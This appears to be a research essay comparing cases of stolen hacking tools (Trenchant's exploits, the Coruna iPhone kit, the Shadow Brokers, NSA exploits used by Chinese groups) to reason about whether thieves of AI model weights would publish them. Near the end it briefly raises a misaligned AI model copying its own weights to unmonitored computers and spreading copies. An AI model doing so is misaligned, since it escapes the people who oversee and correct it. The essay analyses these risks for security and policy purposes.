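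Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison, less than the nine years prosecutors wanted. The Department of Justice put his employer's loss at $35 million, a figure Williams had admitted, based on his own estimate of what two of the eight tools were worth. Trenchant and L3Harris gave the court their own figures in secret. In May 2026 the judge ordered Williams to pay the companies $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he already owed, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. The court had cancelled a hearing on the damages, so outsiders can't tell how the judge arrived at the lower amount.

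On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates and three associates, one of them a suspected member of the ransomware group Trickbot. According to Nextgov, this was the first time the government had used the 2023 law on stolen trade secrets. The sanctions can make it harder for the broker to do business abroad, though they can't recover the exploits.

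Prosecutors said Williams's tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices, but nobody has publicly identified a victim. The government has not named the products the tools attack, so people who use those products don't know whether they were ever at risk or still are. By contrast, Adobe had patches for Hacking Team's Flash exploits within days because everyone could read the code.

Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, considered the case almost as serious as a leak from an intelligence agency. He still thought it unrealistic for governments to develop all their exploits themselves, since many smaller agencies need exploits and the NSA doesn't want to share its own. He expected governments to demand stricter checks on contractors' staff instead. But Williams had spent years in an intelligence agency and was senior enough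 to run the leak inquiry, so someone like him would probably pass such checks.

### An iPhone kit with three known users

Coruna could break into iPhones running any version of iOS from 13.0, released in 2019, to 17.2.1, released in December 2023. Its makers had combined its 23 exploits into five complete chains, each of which could take control of a phone through a web page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes three users of the tool in 2025.

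In February Google captured parts of the kit when an unnamed customer of an unnamed surveillance company used it in an attack. That summer Google found the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, where it infected only selected iPhone users in one area. Google attributed these attacks to UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that later used DarkSword. At the end of the year the whole kit appeared on many fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance and cryptocurrency. The criminals behind these sites tried to infect any suitable iPhone, wherever its owner was.

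The criminals had added their own implant, which searched photos for QR codes and notes for phrases such as "bank account". It also had modules for stealing from 18 apps, most of them cryptocurrency wallets. Its log messages were in Chinese, while the exploits had extensive comments by native English speakers. On at least one site, the criminals had installed the developers' test version by mistake or out of carelessness. Google learned the exploits' internal names from that version, and that the makers had called the kit Coruna.

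Google did not find out how the kit passed from one user to the next, but thought there was probably an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. The age of the exploits fits that idea. Apple had fixed the newest of the browser flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, so all three known users were attacking phones whose owners had not installed the updates. A kit that old should have cost much less than a new one. Other, unidentified users may well have had it earlier, when the exploits still worked on every iPhone.

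iVerify estimated that the attack had affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*. The estimate covers only the criminals' version. A summary of WIRED's reporting in Briefly's *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit* explains that a partner of iVerify counted connections to one of the servers that controlled the implant. Connections are indirect evidence of infected phones, and the criminals had other control addresses, so the true number could be lower or higher. Even a much smaller number would exceed the known victims of the leaked DarkSword kit. Coruna reached all these people although nobody had published it, because one of its owners chose to use it on everyone.

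That choice also ended the kit's secrecy. Google's report listed the addresses of the criminals' websites, and some were still running when it was published. Kaspersky's *Coruna* says the company used those sites to download and decrypt every component of the kit, which a skilled attacker could also have done.

### Who made Coruna

iVerify suspected from the start that Coruna came from the United States, but it expressed very different degrees of confidence. In its press release of 3 March, iVerify (2026) had "some evidence" that the kit was a leaked American government framework. Its co-founder Rocky Cole called this "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet" in a webinar the same day, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says*. Yet iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), which has the same date, states flatly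 that the United States built it. Cole's reasons were the quality of the code and comments that reminded him of inside jokes among American defence programmers. Both are matters of impression, and many people outside the United States write good code and native English.

Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes their claim. Both employees knew the company's iPhone tools, but they spoke anonymously, and nobody has published documents that confirm their account.

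People also disagreed over whether Coruna shared an author with Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023 on the iPhones of dozens of its own employees. The Russian government blamed the United States for the campaign, and the NSA declined to comment. People suspected a shared author because two of the flaws that Coruna exploits had first come to light as zero-days in that campaign. Kaspersky objected that this was not enough evidence. The details of both flaws had long been public, and other researchers had written exploits for them without seeing the Triangulation code.

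Kaspersky then examined Coruna's code and changed its view. Kaspersky (2026) announced on 26 March that one of the kit's five exploits for the core of iOS was an updated version of the one used in Triangulation, written by the same author. The other four used the same framework, and the author had written two of them after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. The updated exploit also checked for the test version of iOS in which Apple had fixed the flaws. The exploit no longer works on that version, so the check serves no purpose in it, but its presence would make sense if the programmers kept one body of code for all five exploits and rebuilt the old one along with the new ones.

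This is much better evidence than a shared flaw, since an outsider who had only read about the flaws is unlikely to have reproduced the code around them. It connects Coruna to whoever made the Triangulation exploit, but doesn't identify them. The public evidence of who they were is still mostly the Russian government's accusation, iVerify's impressions and the accounts of the two former employees. These very different sources agree on the country, so an American origin is likely, though Trenchant's involvement is less certain.

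If Trenchant did make the kit, Williams is an obvious suspect in its loss. Bruce Schneier wrote that a Trenchant employee seems to have sold it to the Russian government. The dates fit, because Williams was selling exploits until June 2025 and suspected Russian spies were using Coruna that summer. But he dealt with a broker, and prosecutors have never said which tools he sold. Google also saw the surveillance company's customer using Coruna before it saw the kit in Ukraine. Operation Zero could have supplied both users, or the kit could have leaked without Williams's involvement.

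Besides Coruna, Russian spies have used other exploits that somebody else seems to have developed. Between November 2023 and July 2024, attackers whom Google linked to the Russian group APT29 infected the devices of people who visited Mongolian government websites. Their exploits were identical or strikingly similar to ones that the surveillance companies NSO and Intellexa had used earlier, according to Lawfare's *Using Exploits to Steal Exploits Is as Old as Time*. Google did not know how the attackers had got them. The software's makers had patched the flaws by the time of the attacks, as Apple had with Coruna's.

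### NSA tools in Chinese hands

Another group had the NSA's Windows tools before the Shadow Brokers did. In May 2019 Symantec reported that on 31 March 2016 a spying group it called Buckeye had used a version of DoublePulsar, the NSA implant that later helped WannaCry spread. The first known target was in Hong Kong, and an hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. These attacks came more than four months before the Shadow Brokers' first message and over a year before they published DoublePulsar. American prosecutors have linked members of the group, also known as APT3, to a Chinese company.

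The dates come from attacks that Symantec recorded, so they don't depend on timestamps inside the files. Symantec identified Buckeye's earlier, secret use of the tools only after the dump, when it could compare the NSA's code with the code from Buckeye's attacks.

Buckeye's files differed from the Shadow Brokers'. Its version of DoublePulsar could run on newer versions of Windows than the published one. The group delivered it with its own exploit tool, which used two flaws, one also used by the NSA's exploits and another that Microsoft did not fix until March 2019. Symantec found no sign that Buckeye had FuzzBunch, the NSA's program for launching exploits. It thought the most likely explanation was that Buckeye had seen an NSA attack, captured the network traffic and rebuilt the tools from that. A poorly protected NSA server or a disloyal insider was also possible but fitted the technical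 evidence less well, because either would probably have given Buckeye more of the collection.

Check Point, an Israeli security company, described a second case in February 2021. A Chinese group known as APT31 had used an exploit that gave full control of a Windows computer to an intruder who already had some access to it. Check Point called the exploit Jian, after a double-edged Chinese sword, and found that it was a copy of an NSA exploit named EpMe. EpMe dated from 2013 and was among the files the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017, but for almost four years nobody had publicly connected it to Jian.

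Check Point concluded that APT31 had made its copy of EpMe in 2014 and was using it by 2015. Even if those dates are wrong, the group must have had the copy before the Shadow Brokers published EpMe. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 14 March 2017, a month before the publication, because the incident response team at the American defence company Lockheed Martin had reported an attack that exploited it. The attack may therefore have used an NSA-developed exploit against an American target.

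APT31 could have captured EpMe when the NSA attacked a Chinese network or another network the group was watching. APT31 could also have broken into a server the NSA used for its operations. Check Point could not tell which. In the first two cases, the NSA would itself have sent the exploit to a machine where APT31 could copy it, so the group would not have had to steal anything from the agency. DarkSword probably reached GitHub in much the same way.

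Jian also shows a gap in RAND's estimates of zero-day lifespans. They would count EpMe's flaw as secret until 2017, although a rival spy service had by then been exploiting it for about two years. An agency that relied on such figures to decide whether to keep a flaw secret would have underestimated the danger to its own country's computers.

### A buyer who called the company

NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that governments use to take over phones. According to an Israeli indictment made public in July 2018, an NSO programmer copied the company's software to an external drive after managers summoned him to a hearing at the end of April about his possible dismissal. He had looked up how to get around the security software that should have prevented the copying. He then offered the code for $50 million in cryptocurrency on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities,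 posing as a hacker who had broken into NSO.

A person he approached told NSO about the offer and kept talking to him while the company investigated. Police arrested him on 5 June and found the drive hidden under his mattress. NSO said none of its material had reached anyone else.

Like Williams, the NSO programmer had legitimate access to the code and wanted money for it. But Williams sold individual tools at market prices to an established broker that dealt in them openly. The programmer offered a whole product to a stranger for an enormous sum. The stranger could not be sure what he was buying or from whom, and had good reason to suspect a trap.

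## Why some thieves published and others did not

The people in the first five rows of the table published hacking tools. Those in the other rows sold the tools, tried to sell them, or used them in secret.

| Case | Who held the material | How long | Sale tried? | Stated reason for publishing | Reason others inferred | Working code published? | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
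| Hacking Team, 2015 | Phineas Fisher | Six weeks from break-in to publication | None known | To stop a company that helped governments spy on activists | Politics | Yes | Never identified |
| Shadow Brokers, 2016–17 | Unknown group | About three years before the first release | Five times | Money | A Russian warning, or a grudge against the NSA | Yes | Never identified |
| Vault 7, 2017 | Joshua Schulte, then WikiLeaks | Schulte about two weeks, WikiLeaks ten months | None known | Public debate, according to WikiLeaks | Revenge on the CIA | Some, but no exploits | Schulte is serving 40 years |
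| OilRig's tools, 2019 | Lab Dookhtegan | Unknown | None known | To expose Iran's intelligence ministry | A foreign spy service's attack on the ministry | Yes | Never identified |
| DarkSword, 2026 | Unknown person | Probably under four months | None known | None given | None established | Yes | Never identified |
| Trenchant's exploits, 2022–25 | Peter Williams | Sold over three years | Yes, eight tools | Did not publish | Money | No | 87 months in prison |
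| NSO's spyware, 2018 | An NSO programmer | A few weeks | Yes, for $50 million | Did not publish | Money | No | Arrested |
| Coruna, 2025 | A surveillance company's customer, suspected Russian spies, Chinese criminals | At least a year in all | Probably resold | Did not publish | Spying and theft | No | No individuals identified |
| NSA exploits in China | Buckeye and APT31 | At least a year before the Shadow Brokers' dump | None known | Did not publish | Spying | No | US prosecutors linked some of Buckeye's members to a Chinese company |

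Schulte is the only publisher in the table whom investigators have identified. Like Williams and the NSO programmer, he was an insider, and an employer can list everyone who had access to the stolen files. The table undercounts secret thefts because owners may never notice them. The CIA's reviewers thought the agency might never have noticed the Vault 7 theft if the files had not been published.

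### A rule for when a thief publishes

A thief publishes when the gain from the public effect, less the risk of getting caught, exceeds what secret use or a sale would bring. In symbols, the thief publishes if

P − R > the larger of U and S.

P is how much the thief values the results of other people seeing the material, such as a company's ruin or an agency's embarrassment. R is the chance that publication exposes the thief, multiplied by the harm exposure would do them, such as prison for an employee or retaliation against a government.

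U is what the thief could gain by using the tools quietly, and S is what a buyer would pay. Both are net of risks, such as the risk that a buyer calls the police. U depends heavily on who the thief is, and for a thief with the right skills it can be far greater than S. The extortion gang CL0P reportedly paid a few hundred thousand dollars for the exploit behind its first mass theft of company files, in 2021. Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that the gang probably earned tens of millions from the theft.

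Phineas Fisher had a strong motive to publish, because Fisher wanted Hacking Team out of business. The risk of being caught must have seemed small, since Fisher had published Gamma's files a year earlier without being traced. Brokers would have paid for the Flash zero-days, but that evidently mattered less to Fisher than damaging the company. Publishing the exploit used for the break-in would have done the company little extra harm, so it made sense to keep it secret.

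Williams had little or nothing to gain from publicity, while Operation Zero was offering contracts worth up to $4 million in total. Publishing a tool would have ended any further payments for it and alerted Trenchant at once that somebody with access to its isolated network had taken the code.

The courts have since given insiders another reason to sell stolen tools rather than publish them. Schulte's sentence for the espionage and hacking counts alone was more than four times as long as Williams's. The different charges and Williams's guilty plea explain part of the gap, but an employee weighing the two options would probably notice the sentence lengths first.

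U and S also fall as a tool ages. By the time somebody put DarkSword on GitHub, Apple had patched the flaws it exploited and three companies had described it publicly. A copy was worth much less to a buyer, so even a small benefit, such as attention from other programmers, might have been reason enough to post it.

Nobody can measure how much a thief values publicity, so it is easy to make this rule fit any outcome afterwards. Specific motives are easier to test because each implies something about when a thief publishes, what they publish and how they deal with money.

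### Failed sales

If thieves publish because nobody will buy, we would expect them to try seriously to sell first, offering their less valuable items as free samples and approaching the buyers who pay most. Only the Shadow Brokers come close, since they tried to sell the auction archive for eight months before giving it away and released their best Windows exploits last. But there is no sign that they approached a broker discreetly. CCDCOE notes that other people soon adapted one of the firewall exploits to newer Cisco software, so the age of the files need not have put buyers off.

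None of the other publishers seems to have looked for a buyer. The NSO programmer tried to sell the code he stole, but police arrested him within weeks, so nobody knows whether he would have published it.

Criminal extortion provides much more evidence of what thieves do when nobody pays. Gangs copy a company's files and threaten to publish them unless the company pays, and many also encrypt the originals. Veeam, Coveware's parent company, reports in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) that 19 percent of the victims Coveware dealt with paid in the second quarter of 2026, down from 36 percent two years earlier. Among victims whose files the gang had stolen but not encrypted, 15 percent paid. Both figures were record lows. Payment rates rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80 percent of cases still ended without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group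 Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

These figures may be too low for victims in general, because they cover only companies that Coveware helped, and Coveware usually advises against paying. Sophos (2026) found that 48 percent of victims with encrypted data paid, close to the average of the past four years. Those victims also get something more useful for their money, because they can test a decryption key immediately, while a company that pays to keep stolen files private has only the thieves' promise not to publish them.

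Gangs often break that promise. When police raided the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found files that it had claimed to delete after victims paid. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer data from Klue, a market intelligence company. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that somebody apparently paid to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group then turned out to have samples. Leaked chats from another gang, the Silent Ransom Group, later revealed the names of several victims who had paid to keep their cases quiet.

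CL0P's later campaigns show why gangs continue even though most victims refuse to pay. Coveware estimates that about 25 percent of victims paid in 2021 and 20 percent in March 2023, but only 2.5 percent a few months later, when the gang exploited a flaw in the file transfer program MOVEit. The MOVEit thefts affected 2,000 to 3,000 organisations, however, so 2.5 percent would still mean 50 to 75 payments, about twice as many as in the previous campaign. Coveware recorded no payments after CL0P's 2024 campaign. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026.

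An extortion gang that publishes one victim's files makes its threat more credible to the next victim. It also loses little, because the files are usually worth much less to anyone else. The Shadow Brokers had no next victim to convince, and their tools were valuable to many buyers besides the NSA. The comparison works better if the auction was a demand aimed at the NSA. But getting the flaws patched was a better option for the NSA than paying an anonymous group for a promise not to publish. A failed sale may therefore explain why the Shadow Brokers gave away the auction archive and the Windows exploits in April 2017, but it doesn't explain why they went public in the first place.

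### Political signals

A government that publishes stolen tools to warn another government would probably do so while the other is still deciding how to act. It would choose material that proves what it has, keep its best tools secret, and care little about money.

The Shadow Brokers' first release fits this explanation well because it consisted of old tools and came while American officials were deciding how to respond to the DNC hack. The April 2017 release, which contained the best material, is a poor fit.

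A government can send such a warning without admitting that it did. *#SorryNotSorry* (Brown and Fazal, 2021) says that states accused of hacking usually neither confirm nor deny it, and argues that this helps keep a crisis stable while leaving open the possibility that the state was involved. If Russia was behind the Shadow Brokers, it could have benefited in the same way. American officials would have suspected Moscow and taken the warning seriously, but they would have lacked the public proof that makes retaliation easier to justify. Russia might have said much the same if it had nothing to do with the leak, so its statements don't settle whether it was involved.

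In a hack-and-leak operation, hackers steal secrets from a target's systems and publish them for political effect. Before the 2016 US election, a group calling itself the Yemen Cyber Army published documents from Saudi Arabia's foreign ministry. Shires, a researcher who studies hack-and-leak operations, suggests that this could have been an experiment by the same Russian hackers who later leaked the DNC's emails.

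None of the other publishers in the table fits the signal explanation well. Fisher had political motives but wanted to destroy a company, not influence a government's next decision. Lab Dookhtegan appealed to ordinary Iranians and made no demand of the ministry.

Some leaks may be aimed at someone other than the victim or its government. In 2025 the hacker magazine Phrack published what looked like a leak about North Korean hacking. War on the Rocks' *The Leak That Targeted the Leakers* (2025) argues that it was probably a clumsy influence operation, and that it damaged trust between hackers and Western intelligence agencies. That is possible, but the damage alone is weak evidence of intent, because almost any leak harms some relationship that a rival would like to harm.

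### Embarrassment and revenge

A thief who wants to shame or hurt the owner has little reason to wait after taking the files. Such a thief would probably choose whatever does the most damage, including emails and personal details that no exploit broker would buy, and wouldn't ask for money. Fisher published everything the morning after copying the source code. Schulte sent his files to WikiLeaks within about two weeks of the theft, and Lab Dookhtegan included the photos and phone numbers of alleged ministry staff. This motive fits more of the publishers than the other two do.

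The Shadow Brokers only partly fit this pattern. They taunted the NSA and exposed its operations, but they had waited about three years before publishing and kept asking for money.

The tactic was fairly new when Fisher used it. In *The Public Interest Hack*, Coleman defines a public-interest hack as a break-in carried out to leak documents with political consequences, in which the hackers also publicize the break-in. She says it emerged from the hacker collective Anonymous between 2007 and 2011. In early 2011, Anonymous hackers published the emails of HBGary Federal, a security contractor whose chief executive had planned to name the group's leaders. The emails revealed a proposal to undermine WikiLeaks by dubious and illegal means. The chief executive resigned, and the company soon ceased to exist. Fisher therefore had some reason to think that a single leak could put a company out of business.

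In most of the 19 hacks that Coleman lists, the hackers published only emails. In four, they also published software or source code, counting Hacking Team, for which her list mentions only the emails. All four involved companies that made tools for spying on people or getting into their devices. Critics of such a company see its product as part of the scandal, which gives them a reason to publish it that they wouldn't have with most other companies' software.

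Coleman distinguishes hacktivists, who say openly what wrongdoing they want to expose, from groups that hide their aims, such as those that leaked files from Sony Pictures and the DNC. She also separates out older cases in which hackers published an enemy's emails for personal revenge and didn't expect much wider interest. Schulte is hard to classify because he apparently had a private grievance but gave the files to WikiLeaks, which had a worldwide audience and gave the leak a public purpose. When the thief and the publisher are different people, the publicly stated reason may be only the publisher's.

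Ordinary staff can also become resentful. In early 2024 somebody leaked chat logs, contracts and technical manuals from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for government agencies. The security company Trellix thinks employee discontent, visible in the chats, probably contributed to the leak. An employee who wants to embarrass the company may find such documents more useful than an exploit, because anyone can understand them.

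Publishers can't be sure that the embarrassment will fall on their target. Shires (2020), in *The Simulation of Scandal*, studied four leaks of private messages and documents belonging to people with influence in American politics. Others attributed the leaks to Qatar, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, all of which denied involvement. Shires describes such leaks as attempts to turn moral judgement against the target, and these attempts can fail if the hacking itself becomes the scandal.

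To see how often this happened, Shires classified up to 50 search results on each of four cases, nearly all of them news articles, by what their headlines emphasised. Coverage of Yusuf Al-Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, was mostly about what his emails revealed. Coverage of Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, was mostly about the hack, perhaps because Bezos disclosed the embarrassing facts himself and hired investigators. Coverage of the other two was split roughly evenly between the content and the hack. Shires suggests that leakers who pose as activists, as they did in the Al-Otaiba case, may keep attention on the content even when few people believe them. Four cases are too few to establish that, but they show that the outcome depends partly on how the victim responds.

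When an agency or company that makes hacking tools is hacked, it has more trouble than other victims turning attention back to the hackers, because hacking is its business too. The NSA had to defend itself after WannaCry and NotPetya, although it carried out neither attack. That difficulty makes such organisations attractive targets for someone who wants to embarrass them.

Shires also found that coverage came in short bursts and resumed whenever the leakers released more documents. That is one reason to publish in instalments, as WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers did. Lasting damage was harder to achieve, and Al-Otaiba soon returned to his usual political circles.

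### Why spy services usually stay silent

Using a stolen exploit is usually very valuable to a spy service, which can start doing so quickly. Buckeye and APT31 used NSA code for at least a year before anyone published it. If either group had published the code, Microsoft could have fixed the flaws and the NSA would have started looking for the leak.

War on the Rocks explains that American officials distinguish between clandestine operations, which hide the operation itself, and covert ones, which hide who is behind them. A service that uses a stolen tool in secret does best when both remain hidden. If it publishes the tool instead, it reveals the theft and can only try to hide its own role, for example by inventing a group of activists.

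An intelligence agency that has stolen a rival's hacking tools has less to lose by publishing them if the rival has already discovered the theft or a patch is about to make the tools useless. The agency may also decide that exposing the rival's staff and methods is more useful than continuing to watch them. Its government then has to accept the risk of retaliation, and the rules for approving such operations can change.

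In 2018, President Trump signed a secret order that gave the CIA more freedom to conduct hacking operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020) cites former officials who said that these operations could include exposing rival services' secrets, and that the CIA had already put Russian and Iranian data online. Under Obama, officials had sometimes discussed a proposal for months or years, but the CIA could now get one approved in weeks. Earlier administrations had also refused to publish hacked banking data because they feared other countries would retaliate against American banks. In *The CIA, Covert Action and Operations in Cyberspace* (2020), Chesney saw the order as a judgement that the old approach had been too cautious.

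One of the operations may have been the OilRig leak. Security Affairs lists it among several operations that a Yahoo News investigation associated with the CIA. Chesney read the investigation as suggesting, but not quite asserting, that the agency was responsible for two data dumps. The CIA's involvement is only suspected, since the three accounts don't confirm one another. The Axios article is by the investigation's lead author, and the other two accounts discuss the same investigation.

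## Would thieves of AI model weights publish them?

Few thefts of valuable model weights are publicly known, so there is little direct evidence of what thieves would do with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by independent experts for governments, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025. That finding doesn't cover any theft that went unnoticed or that a company kept secret.

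Something close to a theft of model weights happened in October 2026, when hackers twice broke into systems used by Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes the models as incomplete model weights and adds that Fireworks at first detected no access to customers' models. It is unclear whose models they were, or whether "incomplete" means half-trained models or parts of files. They may not have been very secret, since at least one affected customer, Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026)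 reports that investigators blamed a criminal group seeking money. None of these reports mentions anyone publishing the models.

### Three early leaks

Weights have leaked before, and those leaks became known because somebody put the files online. In October 2022 an intruder took code and image-generating models from NovelAI, an American company, and the files soon appeared online. Nobody has publicly established who did it or why. NovelAI had built its image model on Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could already download.

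In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The leaker had probably received the files from Meta or an approved researcher, and so didn't need to break in. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The chief executive of the French company Mistral said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on one published by Meta.

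RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) counts one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing LLaMA and the Mistral model. People with legitimate access apparently leaked both, so this is compatible with the International AI Safety Report's finding. NovelAI's loss does look like theft, so the finding presumably concerns the leading general-purpose models.

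The leakers gave away little that was secret. Meta had already sent LLaMA to many outsiders, who could hardly have sold it for much. The leaks therefore show that when many people have a copy and little to lose by posting it, one of them may well do so. They are weaker evidence about whether thieves would publish a closely guarded model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### The group that used Mythos

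In April 2026 a group of outsiders got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but apparently not to its weights. The model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had offered it to only about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, got access on the day the model was announced. They had used it continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the news broke later that month.

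The group could only use the model, so it had nothing to publish, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. It also had good reason to keep quiet, because attention would have ended its access. Even so, the story reached a news agency within weeks. David Lindner, a security executive, concluded that Mythos had "already been breached by China" if a random online group could get in. He offered no evidence for this, but a professional spy service would probably have kept its access secret for longer.

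### Reasons to keep stolen weights secret

Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks a government would gain most from stealing a model that greatly accelerated AI research and that the developer had not yet released. He gives the example of a model that makes such research five times faster. A country that was behind could use the model to catch up with or even overtake the leader. If that country published the weights, researchers everywhere else could speed up too, and it would lose much of its advantage.

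Publishing the weights would also reveal the theft to the developer. The CIA learned of the Vault 7 theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, and an AI company might likewise not know of a theft until the weights appeared online. It would then look for the intruder and tighten its security. Banerjee suggests that an attacker might get only "one chance" for this reason, though he also thinks there could be many. A spy service that still had access to the company's network could steal each new model as it appeared, but if it published one, it would risk losing access to later ones.

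Banerjee expects governments to avoid publication mainly because it would harm them diplomatically if the world knew they had stolen an American model. The extent of that harm is hard to predict. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that the United States has not said how it would respond to the theft of weights, and that it usually works out who carried out a major hack but finds it harder to prove this in public. A government that published weights through an invented group of activists might therefore escape punishment, as Russia did if it was behind the Shadow Brokers. But publication would make it harder for American officials to deal with the theft quietly.

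The developer could probably confirm that the published model was its own. Banerjee describes one method, in which the developer trains its model to give a particular response to a secret phrase, then enters the phrase into a suspected copy and checks for that response. Reporters tied the Shadow Brokers' tools to the NSA in a similar way.

Recognising the published model doesn't identify the thief, but it could narrow the search if the company gave each customer or team a slightly different copy, or if only a few people had access to that version. Publishing is therefore riskier for insiders than for a foreign spy service.

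### Reasons to publish them

Some people might publish stolen weights because they believe powerful AI should be available to everyone. Banerjee considers this very unlikely, because they would first have to break into a leading AI company. He says it could happen if attacking computers became much easier than defending them. AI has already made exploits easier to write, but it also helps defenders, and an exploit is only one part of a successful break-in.

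An activist who publishes weights can also expect more gratitude than one who publishes exploits. Many programmers and researchers want free models for ordinary work, while few people besides attackers and security specialists have any use for an exploit. This could matter a lot to someone who wants approval, though it doesn't make the theft easier.

An employee with a grudge might publish weights to hurt the company. Schulte probably had a similar motive when he sent the CIA's files to WikiLeaks. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so publishing its weights could do the company great financial harm. A whistleblower who wants to show that a company is hiding risks would have less reason to publish weights, because internal emails and test results are better evidence, and releasing a dangerous model would make those risks worse.

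A thief could also publish the weights after failing to make money from them. Banerjee thinks another country might pay more than $100 million for a leading model, but he doubts that the weights are worth so much when free models are only a few months behind. He also thinks selling public access to the model wouldn't bring in much, because the original developer has more computers and lower costs. Brokers publish their prices for iPhone exploits, but no comparable market for stolen weights is publicly known, so a thief might well fail to find a buyer.

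Extortion looks more promising, since an AI company can't weaken the thief's threat with a patch. The threat would remain serious until comparable models were freely available. But most victims of data theft now refuse to pay, and if the company also refused, a criminal gang might publish the weights to make its next threat credible.

A rival government might publish a model to destroy the leader's advantage, even if it had no use for the model itself. This makes most sense for a country far behind, which may lack the computers to benefit much from secret use and loses little when others catch up with the leader. A country in second place would lose its own lead over everyone below it. A less incriminating option for a rival is distillation, training its own model on another model's answers, which can copy part of that model's ability without anyone taking the weights. *US frontier AI companies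 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that American companies and officials are increasingly worried about distillation.

### Which attackers might publish

RAND sorts possible attackers into five classes by capability, from amateurs to the most capable states. It groups employees with outside criminals because defending against either takes similar investment. The table lists the two groups separately because their motives differ. The reasons in the last two columns are inferences from the stolen-tool cases, not RAND's findings.

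| RAND class | Who belongs to it | Likeliest reason to publish | Likeliest reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Attention, or belief in open AI | They seldom get the weights at all |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Attention, or failed extortion | They can try to sell |
| 3, outsiders | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies | Failed extortion | A sale, or secret use |
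| 3, insiders | Disgruntled employees | A grudge, or belief in open AI | Fear of prison, or a sale |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on ordinary operations | A political signal | Continued spying |
| 5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | Destroying a leader's advantage | The advantage of being the only thief with the model |

The attackers most willing to publish a model are mostly the least able to steal a well-guarded one. Insiders are the important exception, because they may already have access. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The cases of stolen tools show how hard it is to guess what an insider would do with model weights. Schulte gave his files to WikiLeaks, while Williams and the NSO programmer tried to make money.

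Better security should reduce thefts and change who commits them. RAND's third level of protection would probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but not a determined state. The International AI Safety Report says that some developers have committed to securing their weights against syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. If the developers that made this commitment succeed, most of the remaining thieves will be spy services, which usually prefer secrecy.

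Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that weights are easier to protect than research ideas. An employee can remember an idea and repeat it to a competitor, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up several terabytes. Almost nobody needs to handle them directly, even to do research with the model. If companies restrict access accordingly, few employees will be able to publish the weights.

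Banerjee adds a possible thief outside RAND's classes, a misaligned AI model that copies its own weights to unmonitored computers. The tool cases offer little guidance on whether such a model would publish its weights. It might try to stay hidden, or it might try to get many people to download and run copies of it.

### How weights differ from exploits

A published exploit loses its value as people install the patch, but published weights can't be patched. The developer can ask websites to remove the files, but it can't delete copies already downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the deliberate release of weights irreversible for this reason, and the same applies to a thief's release. The model will keep its original capabilities, although better models will gradually make it less interesting.

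Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can also train it further to remove its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that one person can make this change and pass the altered model to many others. Altered copies of the leaked DarkSword kit spread similarly.

Patches also affect the thief's decision. A thief who publishes an exploit soon loses the use of it, but a thief who publishes weights still has a working model. The earlier rule for when a thief publishes therefore needs an extra term, V, for what the material is still worth to the thief once everyone has it. With P for the public effect, R for the risk of exposure, U for secret use and S for a sale, as before, the thief publishes if

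P − R + V > the larger of U and S.

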